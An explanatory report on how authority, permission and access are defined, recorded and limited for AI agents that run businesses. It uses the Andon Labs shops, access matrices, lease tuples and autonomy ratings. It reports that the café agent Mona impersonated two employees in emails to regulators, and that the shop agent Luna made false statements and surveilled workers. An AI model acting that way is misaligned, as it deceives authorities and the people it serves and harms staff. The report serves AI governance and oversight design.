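# Authority, permission and organisational change in organisations run by AI agents

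## What a machine-run organisation is, and how capability, access, permission and authority differ

In a machine-run organisation, AI agents do most of the work and take most of the operating decisions. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card, which works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. A person or body still owns the organisation, signs its lease and answers for it to the tax office. This owner is the agents' principal, for whom they act and from whom their authority comes. The principal has to settle what each agent may do and decide, enforce those limits, and keep control over later changes to the arrangement. Companies already handle these problems for human staff with job descriptions, spending limits, countersignatures and boards, and much of the difficulty is finding out which of these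 methods still work for AI agents.

### The Andon Labs shops

Two small businesses give a fairly detailed picture of how this works in practice. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup backed by Y Combinator, opened both in April 2026. Y Combinator's directory entry, *Andon Labs*, gives the company's motto as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". An agent named Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and an agent named Mona manages a café in Stockholm. Luna has run on several of Anthropic's Claude models, and Mona runs on Google's Gemini.

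*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lab took premises on a three-year lease and instructed Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and a connection to the internet. Luna then designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff after about 20 video interviews with its own camera off. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" under a cap of roughly $100,000, which was all the money it had. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that a monitoring system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its system prompt (the standing instructions its makers wrote) and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can then step in over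 Slack.

Luna ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, says that Luna also made false statements, surveilled the workers and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. The shop has made sales but no profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026).

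The most informative episode about authority is a dismissal that the lab made public in mid-August. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Eventually somebody at the lab asked it to search its memory for its own policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways". People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and had to carry it out themselves, because Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop. Headlines saying that an AI fired a human are therefore a little loose, since a person raised the question and Luna's answer became a dismissal only when the employer acted on it. Petersson's description gives Luna more authority. In an interview relayed by Free Press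 Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, he said that the lab would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and that it saw no need to here. This describes a veto over Luna's decision. The lab does not seem to have settled beforehand whether Luna had the power to dismiss, subject to a veto, or only the power to advise.

Mona, the AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm, made several bad purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the odder purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". More seriously, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to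 city regulators. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

Nearly all of this comes from Andon Labs, directly or through reporters who interviewed it, and the lab gains from attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop beyond marketing for the company behind it. The accounts also differ on details. Stan reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while NDTV quotes a post in which the lab says Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. The shops are reasonable evidence that such arrangements exist and of how they can fail, but two shops under one owner cannot show how often such failures occur.

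### From a few agents to agents as managers

Few organisations are close to being machine-run. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals, which Fortune (2026) reported in May, nearly a third of managers framed AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% listed AI agents on the company's organisation chart. Listing an agent on the chart shows little about what it decides, because a firm can list many agents and still leave every important decision to a person.

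Some tiny businesses go further, with agents making the decisions. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the lab had installed seven machines in various companies' offices by that August, and their agents made all the business decisions: what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use. People restocked the machines for a fee at an agent's request.

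The 2026 shops go further because their agents manage other workers. A June report by Fortune (2026) describes each operation as a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, and Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers". Andon Market fits the definition of a machine-run organisation better in its decisions than in its work, since human attendants greet the customers and fill the shelves. People also kept the basic decisions, such as whether to take a lease, how much money to put in and which model to run. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that the café's website names an ordinary Swedish company, Vectorview AB, as its operator. The word "operating" in the definition matters because an owner can leave every daily choice to agents and still have the power to close the shop.

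### Four things that look like one

The worked example here is an invented shop, because the Andon Labs shops are too loosely documented to use. A human owner lets a managing agent commit up to $10,000 a month and up to $2,000 per order. The managing agent delegates purchasing to buying agents and lets each one spend up to $1,500 on one task within 48 hours. A reviewing agent checks every order a second time.

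Suppose one of the buying agents has to restock greeting cards. It knows how to find a wholesaler, compare prices and fill in an order form. This is its **capability**, which is what an agent is able to do with its skills and tools. It pays with the shop's bank credential, the secret key that software uses to log in to the account, and the bank would honour a $50,000 payment made with that key. This is its **access right**, which is what the surrounding software will let an agent do, whether or not the rules allow it. The shop's rules allow it to spend up to $1,500, and this is its **permission**. When it places an order within that limit, the order counts as the shop's own, so the wholesaler ships to the shop and the shop owes the money. The agent therefore has **authority**, which is the standing to make decisions that count as the organisation's own or that change what others may do.

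A person or agent can have some of capability, access, permission and authority without the others, although everyday speech covers all four with "the agent can order cards". After 48 hours the buying agent has lost its permission and authority, but it still knows how to order, and it can still pay if nobody has changed the bank credential. If the bank freezes the account on the first morning, the agent has permission to spend $1,500 but no access right to spend any of it. An agent with permission to ask ten wholesalers for quotes needs no authority to do so, because asking doesn't commit the shop to anything. The owner can double the managing agent's monthly limit without having a login to the ordering software or knowing how to use it, so she has authority without the access right or the capability to place an order.

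An agent can have authority to do something without having permission to do it, so an organisation's internal rules alone do not determine which acts count as the organisation's own. If the buying agent orders $1,800 worth of cards, it breaks the shop's rules, but the wholesaler has never seen those rules and may be able to hold the shop to the order. The law of agency determines when it can.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Mona's order of 120 eggs was a failure of capability. Mona had a budget for supplies and a working way to order them, but did not take into account that the kitchen had no stove. A lower spending limit would have done little because eggs are cheap. When Mona emailed the regulators, it had access to a mailbox that would send whatever it wrote, but it had no authority to write as two named employees. A technical restriction on the sender's name, or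 a requirement that a person approve letters to public bodies, would have helped.

The dismissal is harder to classify. Goryachev, a commentator who examined the case, sees no obstacle in the set-up that would explain the delay, since Luna had its own rule, the record of late arrivals and "the authority to act on both together". This seems right for warnings and extra training, both of which Luna gave. It seems too strong for the dismissal itself, because only the employer, Andon Labs, could end the contract. Luna clearly lacked the capability to keep hold of its own policy for months and notice, unprompted, that the policy applied.

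Writers on this subject use the same words for different things. In computer security, "permission", "capability" and "authority" have settled meanings that all differ from their ordinary ones. The table translates some common uses.

| Word and where it occurs | What it means there | Which of the four it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Permission" in operating systems and in role-based access control | An operation that the software will accept from a given user | Access right |
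| "Privilege" in "least privilege" | A right that the system grants to a user or program | Access right |
| "Capability" in computer security | An unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it | Access right, in the form of a capability token |
| "Authority" in the branch of security built on such tokens | Every effect a program can bring about, directly or through other programs | Access right, counting indirect reach |
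| "Actual authority" in the law of agency | Power to bind the principal that the principal has really given | Authority, usually together with permission |
| "Full financial autonomy" in NBC News | Spending as the agent sees fit, below a cap | Permission and authority |
| "Authority to act" in Goryachev | Being in a position to respond to the lateness | Permission to warn; authority to dismiss is doubtful |

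The fourth row causes the most confusion. When a security engineer says an agent "has authority" over the shop's $50,000, they mean the agent could get the money out, perhaps by asking another program to pay. The owner may well think somebody has approved it.

### Roles, access lists and least privilege

Organisations and computer systems share three long-established devices for keeping capability, access, permission and authority consistent with one another. One is the role, a named position whose duties and rights pass to whoever fills it. In role-based access control, which is standard in corporate software, an administrator gives rights to the role "buyer" and then assigns people or programs to it. This suits agents fairly well, because an operator can replace the underlying model without changing the position. Luna has kept the same job, manager of Andon Market, while running on Claude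 models with different abilities. But a role can grant rights too broadly. If "buyer" carries a right to spend $1,500, every buying agent holds that right for as long as it has the role, even when it has nothing to buy. The example shop therefore ties the money to one task and 48 hours. Titles can also mislead. Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, reproduces the system prompt of the 2025 vending machine, which began by telling the model that it owned the machine. That sentence may have affected the model's behaviour, but it did not transfer ownership.

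An access list records who may do what with a particular resource. The list for the example shop's bank account would let the owner do everything, the managing and buying agents make payments, and the reviewing agent only read the transactions. Such a list is easy to inspect, and removing an agent means deleting a line. But access depends only on who is asking. A plain list does not record what a payment is for or how much of the month's $10,000 has already been spent, so limits of that kind need further software. The bank must also be able to tell the agents apart. If they all log in with the shop's one bank credential, the bank's list has a single entry, "the shop", and the same $50,000 is available to every agent.

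Least privilege is the principle that every user and program should hold only the rights that its job needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of it in computer security in 1975. Applied to the buying agent, it would replace the $50,000 credential with one that pays up to $1,500 and stops working after 48 hours, so that the agent's access matches its permission. A mistake, or a fraudulent email that leads the agent to pay a stranger, could then cost at most $1,500. Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent like Luna, because somebody has to know in advance what the job needs, and the attraction of such an agent is that nobody planned its work in advance. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the lab as having given Luna the premises to "do whatever it wanted" with them, which is nearly the opposite of least privilege. On the shop's website, Andon Market's *On Running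 a Real Business*, a page in Luna's voice, says that Luna turns to "the Board" for broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties. If that self-description is accurate, Luna itself judges when a matter is uncertain enough to need a person. Least privilege also limits the damage from a bad decision without improving the decision, and most limits that still let a shop buy stock would have allowed the eggs and the candles.

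### Why rules written for employees fall short

A company's handbook for human buyers might say only "order sensible quantities", because the company can also rely on judgement, professional duty and fear of sanction, which nobody writes down. A buyer with judgement who has seen the kitchen does not order eggs for it. Professional duty is strongest in jobs such as accountancy and pharmacy, where a professional body can take away a licence, but most people have some sense of what a person in their job does not do. Fear of sanction can deter an employee from writing to a city regulator in a colleague's name, since doing so would risk the employee's job and perhaps a prosecution.

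Software may lack all of these, or have them in a form an owner cannot rely on. The vending-machine prompt reads much like a briefing for a person. After giving the machine's approximate capacity, it added: "Do not make orders excessively larger than this." This is a limit on permission, but it depends entirely on how the model interprets "excessively". The same prompt warned the model that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Bankruptcy is a sanction for a human owner, who could lose a house and a good credit record. The model had neither, and any loss would have fallen on the people who had put up the money. An operator can switch an agent off or replace the model, but it would be rash to build a control on the assumption that this prospect worries an agent as losing a job worries an employee.

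Human employees and AI agents differ in how far an organisation can rely on them to follow unwritten rules, but this difference can be overstated. Luna's months of warnings and training look like what a patient human manager might do, and Petersson's reading is that the AI was no more ruthless than a person would have been. The lab replayed the dismissal scenario on seven frontier models and stated that most of them would have done as Luna did. So the models have something that works like judgement, at least when a person puts the question to them. Human employees often break rules, which is why firms have locks and auditors as well as handbooks.

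Writing everything down does not close the gap either. Luna had written an explicit attendance policy, which Petersson called clearly stated. It failed because nothing triggered a check against it when an employee was late. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe", and it logged the lateness as "no issue". A simple program that compared opening times with the policy and reported each breach to a person would have caught this case and the 17 late shifts before it.

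## Writing an agent's authority down

A program can check an agent's actions against a rule only if somebody has written the rule in a form that software can read. This is simple for opening times but harder for authority over money and other agents. Computer scientists, logicians and philosophers have proposed many ways to record authority, from a plain table to a structured grant with eleven parts. A more detailed record can hold more of what the principal wants, but somebody has to fill in each part, and a part has little effect unless software or a person acts on it.

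### Who may do what to which resource

The access list for the example shop's bank account is one column of a larger table, the access matrix. Lampson proposed the matrix in *Protection* (1971) as a general model of how operating systems protected users from each other's malice or mistakes. Each row stands for a domain, a context with its own powers, such as one user's programs. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. A domain can also be an object, because some programs start and stop others. The matrix for the example shop might look like this.

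| | Bank account | Ordering software | Buying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, pay, close | | stop |
| Managing agent | pay | place order | start, stop |
| Buying agent | pay | place order | |
| Reviewing agent | read | read orders | |

Software can store this table by row or by column. If it is stored by row, each agent has a list of everything it can reach. Lampson calls each entry on that list a capability (a capability token, in the sense of the earlier table). If it is stored by column, each resource has an access list, which records who can reach it. Both methods hold the same information, but storing by row makes it quicker to look up what the buying agent could damage, and storing by column is quicker for finding out who could empty the bank account.

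The matrix records little besides access rights. The owner's cell under "Ordering software" is empty, although every order depends on her authority. The matrix allows the reviewing agent to read orders but doesn't require it to.

Like a plain access list, the matrix needs further software for limits on amount and time. Lampson's system interprets only the entry "owner", which marks who may add entries to an object's column. The program that handles the object has to interpret the rest. Lampson also lets an object's owner attach a procedure that decides each request from its own data. Such a procedure can enforce almost any limit, but a shop owner would have trouble reading a limit written in program code or comparing it with another one.

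### Roles and duties

Researchers who study groups of interacting programs have developed languages, such as MOISE+, that describe a whole organisation, including its duties. According to *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), a MOISE+ description has a structural part and a deontic part. The structural part lists roles, groups and the links of acquaintance, communication or authority between them. The deontic part sets out what each role must and may do.

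In this language, the example shop has the roles of manager, buyer and reviewer. An authority link runs from manager to buyer, and a communication link runs from buyer to reviewer. The buyer may place orders and must send each one to the reviewer, who must check it. Skipping the check was not a breach under the access matrix, but it is here, and an auditor could find it.

Agachan and colleagues used this vocabulary to change a single link in the description of a team of language-model agents. The five-role team wrote business reports on 43 laptops, once in each of two arrangements. In one, the manager could only comment on a worker's output. In the other, an authority link let the manager require a worker to revise, at most twice per run. The models, tools and worker prompts stayed the same. Reports from the team without the authority link scored about 0.09 points higher on five-point scales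 for usefulness and for clarity, after the researchers allowed for differences such as which model did the writing. The team with the link used 51.5% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The differences in score are small, the study covered only one kind of task, and language models did the scoring.

To implement that entry, the experiment stated in the manager's prompt that it had "absolute authority" to send back corrupted work, and used software to insert the manager's directive into the worker's context. The software also limited revisions to two, whatever the models did. The worker faced no penalty for ignoring the directive, so the obligation held only as far as the worker model tended to obey instructions. A MOISE+ description would show both the limit and the obligation as rules of the organisation, but would not show that software enforced only the limit.

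Specifying roles, links and duties also does not establish which acts create a duty or give permission. Suppose the managing agent emails a buying agent about restocking cards. The email might be an instruction, permission to spend $1,500 or a passing thought, and an authority link between the two roles does not determine which it is.

### Acts that count as the organisation's own

In 1995 the philosopher John Searle gave such questions the general form "X counts as Y in context C". A raised hand counts as a bid at an auction but not in the street, and even at the auction it may not count if the rules exclude the person who raises it. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalised this idea as a logic in their 1996 paper on institutionalised power. They write A ⇒ₛ B for "within institution s, A counts as B". An agent has **institutionalised power** when, under the institution's rules, an act by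 that agent, usually as the holder of an office, counts as creating a fact such as a sale, an appointment or a grant. This is close to authority as defined earlier, but the record must also specify the act.

The example shop could have a rule that a lease file counts as a grant of authority by the shop if the managing agent signs it, but not if the reviewing agent signs an identical file. In *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard distinguish an action's physical effects from what the action counts as. Sending the file has the physical effect of causing the software to store it, whoever the sender is. Whether sending it also counts as a grant depends on the sender's role. An ordinary computer log records the physical effect, but to record the grant as well, it has to include the sender's role when the file was sent.

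Some "counts as" rules only classify things, while others create something new. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* gives the example of bikes counting as vehicles for the first kind, and of a raised hand counting as a new bid for the second. A shop's rule that gift tags count as greeting cards only classifies, so it belongs in a list of definitions. A rule about signing leases needs a dated entry each time somebody uses it, because the signature changes the buying agent's position.

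Jones and Sergot's account separates power from permission, so an agent can have either without the other. Suppose the shop's rules forbid the managing agent to sign leases during the monthly stocktake, and it signs one anyway. The buying agent has a valid lease because the managing agent had the power to sign, even though it broke a rule by doing so. Now suppose the owner tells a buying agent that it may take on a helper and give the helper $200 of its budget, but under the rule about what counts as a lease, only the managing agent's signature is valid. The buying agent has permission to sign a lease for the helper, but its signature doesn't create one because it lacks the power. This second mistake seems easy to make in a machine-run organisation, because an owner can give permission in a chat message without anyone updating the software that contains the rule conferring the power.

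An organisation could avoid the stocktake case by making every forbidden grant void. This would be simple, since the software that issues leases could refuse to issue one during a stocktake. But if other software or agents had to work out whether a lease was valid, each buying agent would need to check that the managing agent had obeyed all its rules, including those that depend on facts the buying agent cannot see. Letting the lease stand and dealing with the managing agent separately protects those who relied on the signature.

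Not every framework separates power from permission. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority from its capabilities, but counts both what the agent is permitted to do and what it can require of others as authority. That is probably harmless in a broad account of how to build autonomous systems. But a record with one field for both could not represent the stocktake lease, because the managing agent has the power but not the permission.

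### The world an agent can touch and the changes it can cause

A usable grant has to combine access, authority, money and time. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a way to do this, based on two definitions. An agent's Permission at a given time is defined as the externally enforced boundary of what it may read, which tools and channels it may use and where it may write. Its Privilege is the set of changes to the organisation that its decisions may cause, such as approving work, publishing it, granting or revoking rights, or halting a task. In the vocabulary used so far, Permission is an access right and Privilege is close to authority.

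Zhu separates the two because they need different safeguards. Software can withhold a document or a password before the model starts work, so the agent has nothing to misuse. Privilege is harder to contain this way, because the reviewing agent has to see an order before it can approve it. Zhu would limit Privilege with a narrow scope, an expiry date, a second signature, audits and a preference for decisions that people can reverse. The two also vary independently. In his design, supervising agents can see a great deal but change very little, while reviewing agents can change a great deal but see a case only when it comes up for decision.

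A purchase involves both Permission and Privilege. Access to the ordering software belongs under Permission because the software is a tool. Once the order goes through, the shop owes money, which changes the organisation's position, so a careful record would also list the power to commit the shop under Privilege. A record that listed only the tool would have the same gap as the access matrix.

Zhu puts both into a lease, which he writes as a tuple, or ordered list, of eight terms:

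γ = ⟨a, τ, P, Q, b, t₀, tₑₓₚ, q⟩

- **a** is the agent that holds the lease. Naming it prevents another agent from using the same grant.
- **τ** is the task. A buying agent with a card lease cannot spend the money on candles, even if candles are cheap that week.
- **P** is the agent's Permission for this task.
- **Q** is its Privilege for this task.
- **b** is the budget, which caps the loss if everything else goes wrong.
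- **t₀** is the time at which the lease starts.
- **tₑₓₚ** is the time at which it expires. Because the lease ends by itself, an owner who forgets about it does not leave a permanent right behind.
- **q** is the revocation handle, a reference through which somebody can cancel the lease before it expires.

The holder of the lease can do only what the lease grants, and can pass on only a narrower version of it. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests but makes no broad claim about performance, so the tuple is best read as a proposal for what a grant should contain.

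The eight terms have no field for who made the grant or for the agent's duties, and an auditor would want both. Zhu's system logs every grant, so the log could supply the name. The buying agent's duty to send each order to the reviewing agent would have to go in the task description or in the workflow software around the lease.

### Ceilings and effective authority

A lease's terms are fixed when it is signed, but the reasons for them can change while it runs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) therefore distinguishes an agent's **authority ceiling**, the most authority its principal has declared it may hold, from its **effective authority**, which is what it holds now. Effective authority depends on the ceiling, the current state of the agent and its surroundings, the evidence about the agent that still applies, the claims that evidence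 supports, and the principal's policy. It can fall and recover, but it never rises above the ceiling unless the principal changes the ceiling.

Shajari's running example is a trading agent whose owner tested it in calm markets. When prices start to swing, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply to the agent's conditions. Its effective authority can then shrink to smaller trades or to recommendations only, although nobody has altered the agent. In the example shop, the managing agent's ceiling is $10,000 a month and $2,000 an order. If the owner had tested it only on domestic suppliers, her policy could limit it to $500 an order with foreign ones until she had run new tests. The limit for those orders would then return to $2,000, but no test result could raise it above that.

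Shajari records effective authority in eleven parts: the types of action allowed, the resources, the scope of action, limits on value or risk, the level of autonomy, rights to delegate, requirements for human approval, permitted environments, operating constraints, obligations, and the period of validity. Zhu's tuple does not include obligations. Shajari's prototype covers only trading with a simulated broker, and he presents the results as evidence about that implementation. He credits an earlier framework, *Earned Authority*, with the structure closest to his own, in which grants sit beneath ceilings.

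Software needs a way to compare grants to establish that effective authority is below a ceiling. Shajari writes A ⪯ B when grant A is no more permissive than grant B in any part, so B would allow every request that A allows. For some parts, such as a budget, more permissive means a larger number. For others, such as obligations, it means fewer entries, since an agent with two obligations has less freedom than an agent with only one of them. The ordering is partial, meaning some pairs of grants have no ranking.

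### The buying agent's lease in full

Zhu's eight terms and four further entries, three of them drawn from Shajari's list, give the buying agent the following lease.

| Part of the lease | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent (a) | The buying agent assigned to cards |
| Task (τ) | Restock greeting cards |
| Permission (P) | Read the stock list and past card sales; use wholesalers' websites, the ordering software and the payment tool; write to the order record |
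| Privilege (Q) | Place orders for greeting cards that commit the shop |
| Budget (b) | $1,500 in total |
| Start (t₀) | Monday, 9:00 |
| Expiry (tₑₓₚ) | Wednesday, 9:00, which is 48 hours later |
| Revocation handle (q) | A lease number that the managing agent or the owner can cancel |
| Obligation | Send every order to the reviewing agent before it takes effect |
| Delegation | None |
| Human approval | None within these limits |
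| Granted by | The managing agent, under its ceiling of $10,000 a month and $2,000 an order |

Some leases are easy to compare with this one. A lease for $1,000 of cards that runs from Monday to Tuesday is narrower if the other entries are the same. A lease for $1,800 is wider if only the amount changes.

Suppose the managing agent instead considers a mixed lease, which has the same dates and duties but allows only $500 and covers wrapping paper as well as cards. Only the card lease would allow an order for $1,200 of cards, and only the mixed lease would allow an order for $300 of wrapping paper. Neither lease contains the other, so they are incomparable, and Shajari calls a change from one to the other a lateral reconfiguration.

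An owner might reasonably let the managing agent reduce a buying agent's authority at any time but require her own approval for an increase. Software that checked only the budget would treat the switch to the mixed lease as a reduction, from $1,500 to $500, and allow it. The buying agent would then have authority over wrapping paper that the owner had never considered. It is safer to treat an incomparable change as an increase. According to Shajari, *Earned Authority* does this, and requires evidence for incomparable changes as well as for wider ones. To make a change that is certainly a reduction, the managing agent can keep only what both leases allow, which is $500 for cards.

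The ordering also compares only one grant at a time, so it can't show when several grants together exceed the managing agent's limit. Each $1,500 lease fits within the agent's $10,000 a month, but seven of them come to $10,500. The record therefore needs a running total of what the managing agent has already granted, as well as the terms of each lease.

### What the record leaves out

The lease leaves out why the owner wants cards. Perhaps she wants a varied range that will sell before the holidays, from a wholesaler that takes back unsold stock. If the buying agent spends the whole $1,500 on non-returnable cards in one gloomy design, it has still complied with every term. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards, describes this as a gap between authority as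 the principal understands it and authority as a technical system represents it. The draft argues from general principles and does not measure how often the gap causes harm, but the mechanisms it describes are easy to recognise.

Part of the loss comes from translating policy into software settings. Organisations mostly write policy in ordinary language, and whoever translates it has to resolve its ambiguities, perhaps differently from how its writers would have. The settings may also stay the same when the policy later changes. More is lost when an order leaves the organisation. The wholesaler receives a purchase order but never sees the lease, so it doesn't know that the owner expects to return what she cannot sell. Bucci and Lu think that unwritten expectations like this are most likely to be lost between organisations.

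Authority is also harder to write down for language-model agents because they work out their approach as they go. The buying agent may discover that the best wholesaler requires a $30 trade account, which nobody thought to include in the lease. A strict record would prevent the agent from opening the account, but a record loose enough to allow every step that might prove sensible would also allow many that are not.

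A grant in plain language deals with this better. The owner could write, "Restock the greeting cards for about $1,500, get a good mix, and ask me if anything looks odd." A capable model would probably guess that a small account fee is fine and that 600 copies of one card are not. But "about" and "odd" have the same weakness as "excessively" in the vending-machine prompt, and the same model may read them differently on another day. Software also cannot verify that this sentence grants less authority than the managing agent has. Shajari accepts that instructions steer an agent but denies that they create an enforceable boundary, and Zhu does not count a policy in a prompt as enforcement. The experiment by Agachan and colleagues suggests that written authority can also have unintended effects. Reports from the team whose manager could order revisions contained 53% more hedging words, such as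 "may" and "could".

Machine-readable grants have the opposite strengths. The payment tool gives the same answer to the same request every time, and the managing agent can compare two leases or cancel one. But the tool can check only what the lease has a field for, and adding fields helps only up to a point. The owner could turn "a good mix" into a limit of 50 copies per design. That would stop the worst purchase, but also a sensible bulk order of plain thank-you cards. Shajari makes the more general point that encoding a requirement does not turn it into a protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

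Storing the owner's sentence beside the fields seems the most workable arrangement. The fields set the outer limit, and the buying and reviewing agents use the sentence to judge what is sensible within it. The sentence should be able to narrow the grant but never widen it, so that the payment tool refuses $1,600 however an agent interprets "about". To produce the fields from the sentence, Zhu uses a translation agent, which drafts the task from the owner's words and points out ambiguities but cannot approve its own interpretation. An owner who reads the draft will probably catch a wrong number, but she is less likely to notice that it omits something she took for granted, such as the returns policy.

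## Deciding how much authority an agent gets and when a person must approve

Somebody had to choose the $1,500 limit in the buying agent's lease and decide that orders below it don't need a person's approval. The owner could set the limit by judging what the agent can do and what its mistakes would cost, or she could start low and adjust it based on the agent's results. Either way, she will probably want to approve some actions herself, but the evidence on how well people do this is discouraging.

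### Rating the agent, then lowering the allowance

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a two-step method developed at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Reviewers first rate what a system is technically able to do, from C1 to C5. This rating caps the system's autonomy, which is set from A1 to A5, so a C4 system can have at most A4. The reviewers then judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible harm, whether people could reverse the system's actions, who would answer for them and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they lower the autonomy level and reassess. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before anyone uses it.

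| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | What people do at that A level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called | Runs one small task when a person asks | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Gives advice but takes no action | Give instructions and act on the advice |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that people define | Carries out multi-step tasks, with approval, a way to reverse each action or some other safeguard | Supervise |
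| 4 | Plans and finishes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step | Set goals and limits |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | Makes and carries out decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

One of ExxonMobil's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. A supervising agent passes requests to sub-agents that detect gaps, read job logs and start repair jobs. Each sub-agent rates only C3, but the reviewers rated the combined system C4 because the agents can together plan the whole sequence from a request to find and fix gaps. The company deployed it at A3, where a person monitors the results and approves consequential repairs, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt downstream data. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly by saying that repairs are reversible. But reversibility only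 helps if someone notices the bad repair, and they also warn that a bad repair can lower data quality silently.

A second system advises engineers on oil and gas wells, where staff review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3, but the company allows it only A2 because nobody can independently check its answers or undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well.

Both examples illustrate the method but don't show whether it works well. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates and leave for future work whether different reviewers would assign the same levels.

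The example shop would sit high on this scale, at A4, because its managing agent can place a $2,000 order without asking anyone. The reviewing agent's check doesn't lower this to A3, because A3 requires a person to supervise. Zheng and colleagues expect most real systems to stay between A1 and A3, and want much stronger justification for A4 and A5. A machine-run organisation therefore starts at levels that ExxonMobil's reviewers would treat as exceptional. The owner could still apply the method to each activity separately, allowing A4 for buying stock but only A2 for dealing with city regulators.

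### A profile for each deployment

A level such as A4 is not detailed enough for running a shop, because it doesn't specify amounts, suppliers or names. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a fuller record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation fills in one profile for each use of an agent system in a particular workflow. The profile has seven sections, and the right-hand column gives possible entries for the example shop.

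| Section | What it records | Example shop |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The system's purpose, which tasks are in and out of scope, when it must ask for help, and a named owner | Buys stock; does not hire staff |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, software, kinds of data and legal jurisdictions | Ordering software, bank account, wholesalers' websites |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited, and who checks the consequential ones | Orders up to $2,000 permitted; larger ones need the owner's approval |
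| D. Controls and enforcement | How the surrounding technology holds the system to section C | Payment tool refuses anything over the limits |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests to pass before release and before any increase in authority | Trial orders, some of them deliberately bad |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the system did, what went wrong and what has changed | Order record and a list of faulty purchases |
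| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the system, when the next review is due and what would bring it forward | Owner's signature; new review if the model changes |

Section C contains a register of consequential events, meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, safety or similar effect. For each one, the organisation records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check it must pass, who approves it and where a disputed case goes. At high volume, the Forum accepts checks made by fixed rules in software, without a person.

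The Forum does not consider section D complete if any critical limit depends solely on oversight by AI. So in the shop, the reviewing agent couldn't be the only protection for the bank account, and ordinary software would have to enforce the spending limits too. Two people must also approve the release, the owner of the deployment and the person accountable for its risks. This is a sensible precaution in a large company, but in the example shop the same woman would give both approvals.

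The profile suits the shop's purchasing system as a whole, since seven sections are too many for a single purchase of greeting cards. The managing agent can then issue 48-hour leases within that profile. The Forum based the profile on workshops, working groups and interviews, and gives no results from organisations that have tried it.

### Letting results move the limit

Zheng and colleagues, like the Forum, let an agent earn more authority, but neither gives a formula for how much evidence is enough. Bayesian statistics, which provides rules for revising an estimate as evidence arrives, offers such a formula.

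Suppose the owner approves every order herself and wants to know when she can stop. Before the buying agent has placed any orders, she guesses that 80% will be good. She gives this guess, called her prior, the weight of ten orders, as though she had already seen eight good ones and two bad. After 18 good orders and two bad ones, her estimate rises to 26 out of 30, or 87%. After ten more good orders, it reaches 36 out of 40, or 90%. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses this kind of update as a benchmark for how people learn whether to trust an AI, but the same arithmetic can help an owner decide how much authority to give an agent.

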